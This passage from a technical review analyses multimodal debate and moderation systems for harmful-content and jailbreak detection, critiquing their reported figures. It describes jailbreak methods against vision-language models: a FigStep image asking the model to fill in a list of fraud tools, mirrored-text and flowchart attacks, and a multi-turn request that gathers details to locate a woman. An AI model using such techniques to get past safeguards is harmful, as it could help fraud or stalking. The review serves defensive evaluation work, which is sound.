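Because the system averages the gains, it can keep a revision that made an answer worse or discard one that made it better. If the first answer drops from 0.70 to 0.66 while the second rises from 0.60 to 0.86, the average gain is 0.11 and the system keeps both revisions. If the first rises from 0.70 to 0.88 and the second stays the same, the average gain is 0.09 and the system discards the best answer of the round. Testing each revision separately would avoid both problems. High starting scores can also block revisions if the scale ends at 1. Answers that start at 0.95 and 0.92 can gain only 0.065 on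 average, so a correction to a mistake that sounds convincing from the start can never pass the gate.

The judge doesn't know the correct label either. A higher score means the answer now looks better to the judge, and an answer rewritten to meet a critic's objections may look better without being right.

Lu and colleagues present the gate as a way to save computation by reflecting only when a substantial improvement is expected. But the system can't calculate the gain until it has written the criticism, rewritten two answers and scored them again, and by then the reflection is already done. The direct saving comes from revising two answers instead of four. If the judge scores all answers in one call, a full round takes nine calls, compared with eleven if every debater revised. Three full rounds and a verdict take 28 calls, while immediate agreement takes five. The paper reports that its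 method cuts redundant reflection calls by over 60% compared with revising every agent's answer, which is more than halving the number of rewrites can explain.

The gate may still be useful because it can reject bad revisions and keep useless criticism out of the history. Lu and colleagues say gated reflection was at least as accurate as unconditional reflection, but their published experiment compares it only with no reflection. Reflection raised accuracy on the sarcasm task from 85.1% to 90.2% with four copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and from 80.4% to 82.1% with four copies of LLaMA-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta.

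A gate that selects which cases to debate can save much more computation. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) tests one on a text task, deciding whether one statement supports or attacks another. The system debated the 14% of cases that its confidence test selected and reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.585. Debating every case gave 0.561, slightly less than the best single-agent method's 0.578.

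*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gate for hateful posts with images. In its system, ARCADE, a prosecutor first scans the post for explicit hate. If it finds some, a defender gets one reply before a judge decides. If it finds none, it looks for implicit hate, and the case either ends there or goes to a longer debate. On the paper's own test set, this procedure dismissed 174 of 361 posts in which the text, the image and the combination were all harmless. It dismissed no other posts, so it missed no hateful ones at this stage. Sending every post to the long debate lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 74.5%, so debating easy cases can evidently introduce errors as well as require more computation.

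### Results on three kinds of post

Lu and colleagues used 500 posts for each task. The posts for sarcasm detection come from the MMSD dataset, those for hate detection from Hateful Memes, and those for misinformation detection from GossipCop, a collection of true and false news stories. The table gives accuracy and F1 in percent. ChatEval is an older debate method.

| Detector | Accuracy, sarcasm | Accuracy, Hateful Memes | Accuracy, GossipCop | Accuracy, average | F1, sarcasm | F1, Hateful Memes | F1, GossipCop |
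|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 78.5 | 75.2 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 82.5 | 72.2 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 84.9 | 64.2 | 73.9 |
| ChatEval, four open models | 81.9 | 71.3 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| MV-Debate, four open models | 86.1 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 64.5 | 72.3 |
| MV-Debate, four copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.5 | 69.2 |
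| MV-Debate, four different closed models | 92.3 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 70.9 | 70.1 |

Debate raises average accuracy from 77.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone to 82.9% with four Claude debaters and 84.9% with four different models. The mixed-model version gains 9.8 points over Claude alone on sarcasm, 8.6 on Hateful Memes and 5.1 on GossipCop, but on the last two its F1 is lower than that of GPT-4o alone.

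The two measures together show how accuracy can rise while F1 falls. For N posts with accuracy A, the number of harmful posts that a detector catches is

TP = N × F1 × (1 − A) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

On Hateful Memes, GPT-4o alone therefore caught about 156 hateful posts, and the best MV-Debate setup caught about 117. MV-Debate made 28 fewer errors overall, so it must have raised about 67 fewer false alarms while missing about 39 more hateful posts. That could suit a platform that wants to avoid removing harmless jokes. For a jailbreak detector, missing that many more attacks would be a serious problem that the gain in accuracy obscures.

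By the same formula, some of the other figures can't be right. On GossipCop, GPT-4o's scores imply at least 208 false stories among the 500, while the best MV-Debate version's scores imply at most 199. On sarcasm, ChatEval's scores imply at least 348 sarcastic posts, while the four Claude debaters' scores imply at most 201. Lu and colleagues may have used different posts for different systems or calculated F1 for different classes. In either case, the F1 scores for these two tasks can't be safely compared, so GPT-4o's apparent lead on GossipCop is unreliable.

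The paper also has smaller oddities. Accuracy on 500 posts must be a multiple of 0.2%, so a single run on all of them could not give 92.3% or 82.1%. For MMSD, the paper cites an unrelated dataset about detecting stress from physiological signals, evidently because the two share a name. Even without these problems, only the larger differences would deserve much weight, because the standard error of an accuracy near 80% on 500 posts is about 1.8 points.

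Independent evidence on MV-Debate is scarce. *MM-StanceDet* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, used it as a baseline for detecting whether a post supports or opposes something. The paper treated MV-Debate as text-only, although its agents read images, so the test does not replicate the original.

### Closed models control every version

The labels "open" and "homogeneous" in the MV-Debate paper apply only to the debaters. In every version, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the criticism, and GPT-4o gave the verdict. So even when the debaters were four copies of LLaMA-4-Maverick, a stronger model chose which argument they would all read next, and another stronger model made the final decision.

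This could explain much of the improvement for weaker models. On sarcasm, LLaMA-4-Maverick scored 75.4% alone and 82.1% in the debate, just below the 82.5% that Claude Sonnet 4 scored alone. On Hateful Memes, it improved from 67.8% to 74.4%, just below GPT-4o's 75.2%. An operator might have done as well by using one of the closed models alone.

The version with four Claude debaters is better evidence that the procedure itself helps. Its debaters and judge are the same model, and the other two control models were less accurate than Claude at detecting sarcasm when each worked alone, yet accuracy on that task rose from 82.5% to 90.2%. The four different open models also beat each closed model working alone on sarcasm and GossipCop, but on Hateful Memes they scored 76.0%, below Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.4%.

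Sun and colleagues measured the judge's influence in ARCADE by using a weaker and a stronger Qwen model in different combinations of debaters and judge. Accuracy was 62.0% with the weaker model in every role and 80.0% with the stronger one. It was 73.8% with weak debaters and a strong judge, and 70.3% with strong debaters and a weak judge. Both roles affect accuracy, the judge somewhat more, so a fair test of an "open" debate system also needs an open judge.

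### Passing on the best argument or all of them

The most instructive experiment in the MV-Debate paper varies what the agents read between rounds. Normally they see only the best-scoring argument from the previous round, but in the alternative they see all the arguments. The table shows accuracy on the sarcasm task.

| Debaters | Best of these models alone | Debate, all arguments passed on | Debate, best argument passed on |
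|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of LLaMA-4-Maverick | 75.4% | 70.1% | 82.1% |
| Four copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.5% | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| Four different open models | 75.4% | 72.0% | 86.1% |
| Four different closed models | 82.5% | 82.2% | 92.3% |

When the agents read everything, the debate was no better than a single model, and with LLaMA-4-Maverick it was five points worse. Passing on only the best argument added 10 to 14 points, much more than reflection or mixing models added and far too much to be sampling error.

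The stopping rule may be part of the reason. The debate continues only if the agents disagree, so on a yes-or-no question at least one of them must be wrong. An agent that reads all four arguments therefore reads between one and three that reach the wrong answer, while an agent that reads only the best argument reads at most one.

Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, model this effect. They assume that an agent which has read Nₑ wrong arguments answers correctly with probability

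p = e^(−αNₑ),

where a smaller α means that the agent is harder to mislead. With α at 0.5, the probability is 61% after one wrong argument, 37% after two and 22% after three. The model is crude, since it ignores how many correct arguments the agent has read and assumes that an agent who reads no wrong ones always succeeds. But it does explain how more discussion can make a group less accurate. Tian and colleagues' remedy is to evaluate the arguments before each new round and remove those that seem wrong.

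If the judge picks a wrong argument, all four agents read it without seeing a competing one. In Cui and colleagues' example of the police cordon, one agent might notice the cordon while the other three describe a motivational picture. A judge that scores plausibility could prefer one of those three descriptions. The three agents could still look at the picture again, but they would not know that the fourth had noticed the cordon.

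Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, therefore choose messages for their disagreement. A filter agent selects answers that differ from each other and from the majority, and passes them on unchanged. They tested small language models on six text tasks, with these average accuracies:

| What the agents read | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one agent alone | 49.4% | 63.1% |
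| All messages | 54.3% | 68.9% |
| The most confident half | 58.0% | 61.4% |
| Messages that disagree | 64.0% | 71.1% |

Reading everything helped here, so it does not always do the damage seen in MV-Debate. Filtering by confidence helped one model and hurt the other. The disagreement method did best with both models, but its agents also saw the majority answer and a measure of each answer's uncertainty, so the filter may not be the only reason.

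These results don't show whether MV-Debate benefits from removing weak arguments or from spreading the judge's opinion. Lu and colleagues did not try passing on a randomly chosen argument, which would help separate these explanations because it would shorten the history without using the judge's preference.

### The four readings and the number of rounds

Lu and colleagues also removed one debater at a time on the sarcasm task. Removing the Modality Contrast agent reduced accuracy the most, from 82.1% to 75.7% with LLaMA-4-Maverick and from 90.2% to 85.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the Surface Analyst reduced it the least, by 1.7 and 2.6 points respectively.

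Sarcasm often depends on a clash between words and picture, so this ranking may not hold for other kinds of harm. Implicit risk often involves no clash. The police cordon shows what the obstacle is without contradicting the question about overcoming it. For jailbreak detection, the agent should probably check what the image adds to the request, as well as whether the two conflict.

When the experiment removes one reading, it also lowers k from 2 to 1, so with three debaters only one answer is revised per round. A test using four agents with identical instructions would have shown whether the different readings matter or whether four attempts are enough.

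*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) offers some outside support by comparing debate methods on text tasks and on tasks that combine text with images. Debates with several perspectives improved results on tasks with images but did little for text alone, and sometimes made results worse. The likely reason is that an image and a text contain different evidence, so agents with different instructions have something new to contribute. Cooperative debates also did better than adversarial ones.

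With LLaMA-4-Maverick on sarcasm, MV-Debate's accuracy rose from 76.6% after one round to 82.1% after three, and a fourth round made no visible difference. Aetheria and the Multi-Agent Judge got most of their benefit in the first round. This is partly because the systems define a round differently. MV-Debate's agents write their first answers in parallel and cannot read one another's until the second round, while the Multi-Agent Judge's defender replies to the critic in the first. One round of MV-Debate is closer to four separate opinions with some editing than to a debate, and it was only 1.2 points better than the model alone.

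The size of the underlying model had a larger effect than the rounds. When Lu and colleagues replaced a Qwen2.5-VL model of 7 billion parameters with one of 72 billion, MV-Debate's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% on sarcasm and from 62% to 79% on hate.

### Evidence from outside the post

The Social Contextualist is supposed to supply cultural knowledge, but it has no search tool and can use only what its model learned in training. This seriously limits its ability to detect misinformation, because a false story can be plausible.

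*MAD-Sherlock* (Lakara, Channing and colleagues, 2025), which looks for real photographs with misleading captions, gave its agents such a tool. It searches the web for other pages that show the same picture and passes summaries of them to the debaters. With the open model LLaVA, the search raised accuracy from 77.1% to 86.2%. Letting agents change their minds also mattered, since a debate without the search in which they defended fixed positions before a judge reached only 66.7%.

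Other users' reactions can provide context too. In *ContextAware* (IJCAI 2025), Wei, Li and colleagues look for harmful images in comments on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The comments are on videos about relationships between Black and Chinese people, where commenters often express racism through apparently innocent pictures. One commenter posted a picture of a dark drink beside a bottle of yellow liquid.

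The agents in ContextAware pass results along and do not debate. The system first groups near-identical images so that it analyses each group only once. One agent then reads the video's title and hashtags, the 20 most-liked comments and 5 random ones, and summarises the mood. Another examines the most-liked tenth of the images under each video. A third studies the images that look harmful, groups the explanations and turns them into general principles. The last agent uses these principles and the summary to judge each remaining image. All the agents run on GPT-4o.

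The reported accuracy is 90.9% for comments on couples with a Black man and 88.6% for those with a Black woman. Without the learned principles, it falls to 77.2% and 60.9%. GPT-4o without the agents scores 29.4% and 35.9%, too low for a credible baseline. On a yes-or-no task, reversing each of its answers would have given 70.6% and 64.1%.

The main results also have problems. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 78.7% for both groups, which contradicts its table. The F1 scores in the table, 0.785 and 0.845, are too low for the reported accuracies. About 44% of the images in the first group and half of those in the second are harmful, so F1 would have to be at least 0.88 and 0.87, respectively. Unless Wei and colleagues tested the system on a different selection of images, some of these numbers are wrong. Learning from widely shared cases is still a reasonable idea, but a private request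 to a VLM has no likes or replies to learn from.

### Agents that represent a user's own standards

All these systems treat each post as having one correct label. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that people disagree about what is hateful. Its text-only system, PRISM, keeps a profile of each user with a threshold for each of ten features, such as insult, violence and dehumanisation.

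A manager agent reads a comment and consults up to three experts: a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. The manager tells them how sensitive the user is to each relevant feature. If the experts disagree, the manager can call a "ghost" agent that answers as the user would, and a final agent makes the decision. MV-Debate's four agents differ in the evidence they look for, while the ghost agent judges that evidence as a particular person would.

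The profile changes with feedback. When a user hides a comment whose severity s is below the current threshold t, the new threshold is

t′ = (1 − α)t + αs, with α = 0.1 + 0.2(1 − κ),

where κ is the number of comments the user has rated divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose someone with 10 ratings and a threshold of 0.60 hides a comment of severity 0.20. Then α is 0.28 and the threshold falls to 0.49. After 100 ratings, the same action would lower it only to 0.56.

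Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,702 judgments by 100 people. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a single rule for everyone reached a macro F1 of 61.8%, one agent with access to the user's profile reached 74.5%, and the full system reached 81.5%. Access to the profile improved the score more than the additional agents did. PRISM caught 750 of the 752 comments that users considered hateful, but it also flagged 311 of the 950 they considered acceptable, or about a third.

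These results may be too favourable, because the profiles may rest partly on the same judgments the system is tested on. The test has about 17 judgments per person, and each person supplied only 10 to 25 in total. In a separate experiment with held-out judgments, personal profiles did beat the common rule after as few as two ratings.

Personal standards make sense when a filter protects the person who sets them, but they don't work for deciding whether a model should answer a dangerous request, because the requester may be the attacker. Gajewska and colleagues likewise leave basic safety rules to the platform and reserve personal settings for cases that depend heavily on context.

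## Agentic Moderation, which screens a request and corrects the answer

Ren and colleagues designed *Agentic Moderation*, released in October 2025, to defend against jailbreaks. It controls what a VLM writes in reply to a request, whereas MV-Debate and PRISM judge posts that people have written. One agent screens the request, another answers it, and others check the answer and send it back for correction, with no debate between them. With the screening and correcting agents both switched on, the attack success rate (ASR) fell for two of the four models tested, stayed the same for one and rose for one.

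### From request to corrected answer

A coordinator passes each request through four agents:

1. Shield reads the text and image and sorts the request into one or more of 45 policy categories, such as fraud or self-harm. The category determines an action (block, reframe or forward) and a short note on what the answer should and should not do.
2. Responder, the VLM that the system protects, answers the request under this guidance.
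3. Evaluator classifies the answer as a refusal, a completion or "non-following", and scores completions from 1 to 5.
4. Reflector looks for harmful content in the answer. If it finds any, it names the issue and a fix, and Responder writes the answer again.

*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes the screening step in more detail. Its published rules cover 42 of the 45 categories. They block requests in 13 categories, including terrorism and malware, and reframe those in 28, including fraud and hacking. Only requests for advice on government decisions are simply forwarded. Reframing steers the model towards a safe answer on the same subject. For hacking, the rules allow general security advice but forbid working attack code. When a request fits several categories, the strictest action applies.

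Even when Shield chooses "block", it passes the original request to Responder, along with the guidance and the chosen action. The model therefore receives an instruction to refuse, which it may not follow. Ordinary software that stopped these requests before they reached the model would not have this weakness.

In Aetheria and MV-Debate, agents examine the same material and an arbiter settles their disagreement. In Agentic Moderation, much as in AutoDefense, each agent has a different job and works on what the previous ones produced. No agent defends the answer against Reflector's complaints, so a mistaken complaint leads to a rewrite just as a sound one does. MV-Debate also uses reflection, but it revises arguments about a verdict and keeps the revisions only if a judge scores them higher. Agentic Moderation rewrites the text that the user will read, and no judge checks whether the new version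 is better.

*RAIL Guard* (2026), a later system for language-model agents, also corrects answers. Unlike a system that simply blocks an answer and tries again, it gives the rewriting model the safety criteria that the answer failed and the reasons it failed them. Developers can also train a model to redirect harmful requests itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards safe help, including indirect help. In a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, this training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and more helpful.

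Ren and colleagues describe their loop as continuing until the answer is safe, but they allow at most two passes and do not explain what happens if the second fails. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a text system for medical questions, allows three revisions. If the answer is still unsafe, the system blocks it and advises the patient to see a professional. Without a final block, a loop could release an answer that its checker has rejected.

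### One request followed through the agents

The worked example in *Agentic Moderation* comes from FigStep. An image shows a heading about tools for faking business transactions, followed by an empty numbered list. The text asks the model to complete the list. Without protection, the model described three tools, including some that could be used for payment fraud.

Shield classified the request as fraud and chose to reframe it. Its rules required Responder to explain scams in general terms and prohibited writing phishing emails or scam scripts. The new answer was milder and urged lawful use, but it still suggested software for producing realistic business documents. The rules did not prohibit this because the request involved neither phishing nor a script.

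Reflector flagged the answer for listing tools that could enable fraud, and suggested writing about legitimate software testing instead. Responder then described simulated payments, made-up test data and document templates for a closed test environment.

The last answer is clearly safer, but the published steps are inconsistent. Reflector's criticism mentions fake credit cards and payment gateways, which appear in the unprotected answer but not in the one written under Shield's guidance. The example may combine two separate runs, so it is weak evidence that Reflector catches harmful content that Shield misses.

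Another published example shows the limits of fixed categories. A user asks how to persuade a friend to put on a screen protector the wrong way round, and Shield classifies this request as fraud too. Fraud may be the closest category, but rules about phishing don't help much in answering a question about a prank.

### The non-following rate

Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, proposed the method that Evaluator uses to classify answers. Many earlier studies searched for refusal phrases and counted every other answer as a successful attack, so that ASR = 1 − refusal rate. This treats nonsense as harm. Ren and colleagues therefore count irrelevant or nonsensical answers separately, as non-following:

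ASR + non-following rate + refusal rate = 1.

The choice of formula matters most for Llama 3.2 Vision, whose ASR without protection would be 79% under the older formula and is 6% under the new one. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren and colleagues found that Llama often mistook a harmless picture for a request to identify someone and replied that it could not do so, even when they asked it to read the words in an image. They trace many of its non-following answers to this mistake.

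A successfully reframed answer is hard to classify under this scheme. Ren and colleagues define refusal broadly enough to include a safe alternative, but Evaluator's published instructions allow only "hard refusal", non-following and completion. The final answer in the fraud example fills in the list, so Evaluator could reasonably label it a completion. The instructions have Evaluator judge the safety of the request, but not of the answer. The ASR is supposed to count only harmful completions, but Ren and colleagues do not explain how they separated these from safe ones, so some successful repairs may be counted as successful attacks.

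### Results with each agent on and off

Ren and colleagues drew 100 requests from each of five attack sets: FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, SIUO, AdvBench (here, images with altered pixels) and a set that puts harmful instructions in flowcharts. They sent all 500 to four open VLMs, with Shield and Reflector each switched on or off. They never switched Evaluator off, and their timings leave it out, so it probably only scored the results.

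| Model | ASR, no agents | ASR, Shield | ASR, Reflector | ASR, both | Non-following, no agents | Non-following, both | Refusal, no agents | Refusal, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 54% | 55% | 53% | 17% | 17% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% | 66% | 65% | 63% | 9% | 9% | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% | 64% | 62% | 63% | 12% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama | 6% | 26% | 26% | 23% | 73% | 39% | 21% | 38% |

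Averaged over the four models, using both agents lowered the share of harmful answers (ASR) only slightly, from 52% to 50.5%. Refusals rose from 20% to 32%, and irrelevant (non-following) answers fell from 28% to 17.5%.

In the abstract, Ren and colleagues claim more than their results show, saying that the system reduces ASR by 7–19% and raises refusals by 4–20%. With both agents on, ASR changed by −15, −8, 0 and +17 percentage points. The two reductions are 22% and 11% in relative terms, so the abstract's range matches neither the absolute nor the relative changes. Refusals rose by 8 to 17 points. *SHIELD* does report a 19-point fall in ASR, for LLaVA-1.6.

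That result is hard to reconcile with the table, because the two papers report the same figures for the unprotected models but different figures for Shield. *SHIELD* reports an ASR of 52% for LLaVA-1.6 and 12% for Llama, while *Agentic Moderation* reports 66% and 26% for Shield alone. Neither paper explains these 14-point gaps, which are as large as the biggest reduction from Shield in the table. It is therefore unclear how well Shield works, even on the same collections of attacks.

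Adding Reflector to Shield lowered the ASR by one to three points for all four models, but differences this small could be due to chance in a test of 500 requests. Ren and colleagues recommend the combination as the best overall trade-off, though the evidence that it is better than either agent alone is weak.

More than half of the attacks on LLaVA and Qwen still succeeded with every component switched on. Yet Ren and colleagues write that one reflection is usually enough to reach "safety convergence". If that means Reflector had no further objections, it must have approved many answers that Evaluator counted as harmful. The paper does not report how often Reflector objected or how often the rewrite fixed the problem. Reflector may have missed the harm, or the model may have ignored the correction, and these problems would need different fixes.

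### Why Llama gave more harmful answers

With both agents on, Llama gave 34 fewer non-following answers per 100 attacks, offset by 17 more refusals and 17 more harmful answers.

The likely explanation is that Llama had been harmless mainly because it misunderstood the task. Shield's guidance described the type of request and how to respond, so Llama answered more often, sometimes harmfully. Ren and colleagues emphasise the rise in refusals. But a confused reply does no damage, and an operator who wants to prevent harm would consider it a failure if harmful answers nearly quadrupled.

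Answering more often may not fully explain why Llama gave more harmful answers. Excluding non-following responses, the harmful share of its answers rose from 22% (6 of 27) to 38% (23 of 61). Llama may be worst at refusing the requests it had previously misunderstood. The guidance may also have made it more compliant in general, or Evaluator may have counted safe redirected answers as completions. Having people read a sample of the answers would help to settle this.

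### Results by type of attack

The next table shows how the ASR changed when both agents were switched on, in percent.

| Attack set | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 37 → 2 | 21 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 3 → 30 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 69 → 44 | 81 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 7 → 17 |
| FigStep | 66 → 80 | 74 → 80 | 78 → 71 | 13 → 38 |
| SIUO | 87 → 82 | 86 → 84 | 78 → 87 | 6 → 22 |
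| Flowcharts | 86 → 62 | 96 → 98 | 99 → 100 | 1 → 8 |

Each figure is based on 100 requests, so a change of less than about ten points is weak evidence. The clearest gains are for the two LLaVA models on AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench. The loop did little about implicit risk, which is one of the main reasons for using agents that can reason. On SIUO, where the risk is implicit, no model improved by more than five points and Llama became clearly worse.

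The increases for LLaVA on FigStep may have the same cause as Llama's. Non-following answers fell from 34% to 12% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 26% to 13% for LLaVA-1.6. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren and colleagues found that LLaVA cannot reliably read words in an image, although it picks up some of their meaning. Shield names the type of request, which may have given the model part of what it could not read.

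The published per-dataset results contain errors. The three rates should add up to 100%, but for unprotected LLaVA-1.5 on AdvBench, the ASR (37%), non-following rate (2%) and refusal rate (95%) add up to 134%. Most of the large discrepancies are in the rows for unprotected models. The errors are probably in the refusal rates, because the other two columns average out close to the overall results. Four of LLaVA-1.5's five baseline refusal rates are also identical to those in the Shield row below, which suggests a copying mistake. The ASR figures above are probably still usable.

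The paper's text also contradicts its table on which attacks succeed least. According to the text, flowcharts and SIUO have a relatively low ASR. In the table, they have the highest baseline rates for both LLaVA models, and flowcharts have the highest for Qwen. AdvBench has the lowest for all three. *Seeing the Threat* also reported the lowest success for AdvBench and the highest for SIUO, so the table is more plausible. It is also unclear which Llama model the researchers tested, since the set-up names Llama 3.2 Vision and the tables list Llama 3.1.

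### Whether the 45 categories help

An experiment in *SHIELD* replaced the category rules with one general rule that required the model to follow core safety principles, be helpful and avoid harmful, illegal or dangerous content.

| Guidance | ASR, LLaVA-1.5 | Non-following, LLaVA-1.5 | ASR, Llama | Non-following, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 6% | 73% |
| General rule | 54% | 20% | 12% | 44% |
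| Category rules | 71% | 14% | 12% | 37% |
| Category rules and action | 56% | 16% | 12% | 36% |

The general rule prevented as many harmful answers as the full system. For LLaVA-1.5, the category rules worked only when they came with an explicit instruction to block, reframe or forward. Ren and colleagues suggest that this model has too little knowledge of the finer categories to use them. For Llama, the categories reduced non-following answers but not harmful ones.

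Replacing the classifier with a different model changed the results by no more than two points. Ren and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but the same result would occur if the exact category had little influence on the answer. Either way, one VLM with a short safety instruction is a serious alternative to Shield, and it needs no classification call.

### Usefulness and running time

Ren and colleagues used MMBench, a general test of image understanding, to check whether the models remained useful. With both agents on, Llama's score fell from 74% to 68% and Qwen's from 92% to 90%, while both LLaVA models gained two points. All 16 published scores are even numbers, as they would be if the sample had 50 questions. If so, Llama answered only three fewer questions correctly, and none of these changes is reliable.

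The sample may also have been easy. *Agentic Moderation* reports unprotected MMBench scores of 80% for LLaVA-1.5, 82% for LLaVA-1.6 and 92% for Qwen2.5-VL, while Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report 65%, 68% and 84% for the same models in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*.

The main problem is that MMBench asks ordinary questions, so even a larger sample would not show whether a safety layer makes a model refuse harmless requests that look risky. Zhang and colleagues tested for such refusals by pairing each harmful request with a similar legitimate one, such as how to evade taxes and how to reduce them legally. They tried several defences, including AdaShield, which, like Shield, adds safety instructions to the prompt. With AdaShield, LLaVA-1.6 answered only 11% to 29% of the legitimate requests, depending on the topic, compared with at least 99% when unprotected,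 yet its MMBench score fell by less than four points. A stable MMBench score is therefore poor evidence that Agentic Moderation avoids excessive refusals.

The reported running times are low, averaging 0.015 seconds for Shield, 1.5 seconds for reflection and 9.5 seconds for generating the answer. But in *SHIELD*, Ren and colleagues measured 1.2 to 2.7 seconds for classification alone, depending on the classifier. The 0.015 seconds probably covers only looking up the rules once the category is known.

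The reflection time probably leaves out most of the rewriting too. For Llama, generation took 19.1 seconds and reflection took 1.4. If those 1.4 seconds included full rewrites, Llama could have rewritten at most about one answer in 13. The generation time may include the rewrites, but Ren and colleagues give no time for the models without agents, so the extra time cannot be calculated.

### Missing comparisons and a stronger form of reframing

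Ren and colleagues did not run any other defence, such as the guard model Llama Guard, on the same requests. They also did not measure detection separately, although they could have reported recall for both Shield, which assigns every request a category, and Reflector, which labels answers as safe or faulty. A false positive rate would have required harmless requests as well. The ASR does not show how well the agents detect attacks, since Shield might recognise nearly every attack on LLaVA and still appear to fail because LLaVA does not follow the guidance.

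Zhang and colleagues provide a rough comparison with other defences. In their method, EchoSafe, a single model writes and stores a short safety lesson after each answer, and the system adds the most relevant lessons to later prompts. On MM-SafetyBench requests that combine a generated picture with written text, EchoSafe and AdaShield each cut LLaVA-1.5's ASR from 58% to about 1%. Agentic Moderation cut it from 69% to 44% on its own sample. On SIUO, EchoSafe raised Qwen2.5-VL's share of safe answers from 31% to 58%, while Agentic Moderation brought Qwen no improvement.

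The samples and judges differ, so only the large gaps mean much. The test also suited EchoSafe, because EchoSafe processed requests one category at a time and could learn from a run of similar cases. On a set of chat questions whose safety depends on the situation in the picture, EchoSafe lowered Qwen's score on the safe cases from 97% to 66%.

Shield's reframing has a weakness, since it leaves the harmful request in the prompt. *ReFrame* (Jiang, Rong et al., 2026) replaces the request instead, using two agents that share one small VLM. The first agent writes a "risk card", with the apparent intent and what the answer must avoid, and a "utility card", with the harmless purpose and details worth keeping. The second agent uses these cards to write a new request and decide whether to forward the image. If the risk card lists no problem, the second agent keeps the original task. The main model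 then answers without seeing the original wording.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple safety reminder, which allows a comparison between adding advice and replacing the request. The table gives safety scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Mirrored-text attack | SIUO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 70 |
| Safety reminder | 56 | 84 |
| ReFrame | 99.8 | 92 |

The attack in the first column uses mirrored text and elaborate instructions to hide its purpose. A reminder leaves those instructions in place, which may be why replacing the request helped much more. On SIUO, the reminder alone produced about two thirds of the gain. ReFrame also raised the usefulness score from 84 to 96 on harmless requests that look dangerous.

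Some of the evidence on usefulness is doubtful. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, ReFrame raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 36% to 64%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so something probably went wrong in the baseline test. Rewriting also makes the main model depend on a weaker one. If the small VLM overlooks a hazard and withholds the image, the main model cannot notice it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that missed hazards can leave a harmful purpose in the rewritten request. They mainly tested fixed attacks in single requests, so their results provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the rewriting or spread a request over several turns.

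## Detecting jailbreaks spread over a conversation

A user can spread a harmful request over several turns, each made up of a message and the model's answer, so that no single turn reveals it. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a woman outside her house and asks about the building's style. In later messages, the user asks which town has street signs like the one in the picture, and when the gym across the road is busiest. A guard that reads each turn separately would probably pass every turn, although together the answers could help a stalker find her.

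For text conversations, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give this a formal definition. Let g(tᵢ) be the risk score of turn i on its own, and G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) its score in light of everything before it. Risk has accumulated if the conversation as a whole breaks the rules and

maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ, but maxᵢ G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ,

where τ and θ are the alarm thresholds for single turns and for conversations. By this definition, a detector without memory misses the attack however well it reads each message.

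### What a detector has to remember

A detector can keep the whole conversation or a condensed record of it. Mishra and colleagues tried a record made up of three measures:

- **Drift:** how far the conversation has moved from the user's first stated aim. It equals 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ), where e₀ and eₜ are vectors that represent the aim and the conversation so far.
- **Disclosure:** how much the model has revealed about each person or organisation, weighted by sensitivity. The measure squares the completeness of each profile, so revealing the last few facts adds more than revealing the first few.
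- **Compliance:** whether the model's refusals have become rarer over the last few turns.

They tested it on synthetic eight-turn conversations, in which each harmful type had harmless counterparts on similar topics. A weighted sum of the three measures had an AUROC of 0.60, where chance is 0.50. With the threshold set to catch about 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. This was partly because the disclosure measure counts names and places, and harmless conversations about Marie Curie contained more of these than harmful ones about invented people.

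GPT-4o mini separated the two groups perfectly when given the full transcript and asked once for a judgment. A small network trained on the three measures and several other features scored 0.99. The perfect score suggests that the synthetic conversations were easy, as does a second test in which people wrote the harmful messages. On that test, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 fell from about 1.0 to 0.70, and the small network fell to 0.92. Qwen3Guard, which has only 0.6 billion parameters but also read the whole transcript, reached 0.997. Keeping the full text seems to work well for conversations short enough to fit in one prompt.

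Mishra and colleagues also found a problem with CoSafe, an existing test set. In their version, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so a detector that only counts messages gets a perfect score.

### FragGuard and the price of taking the maximum

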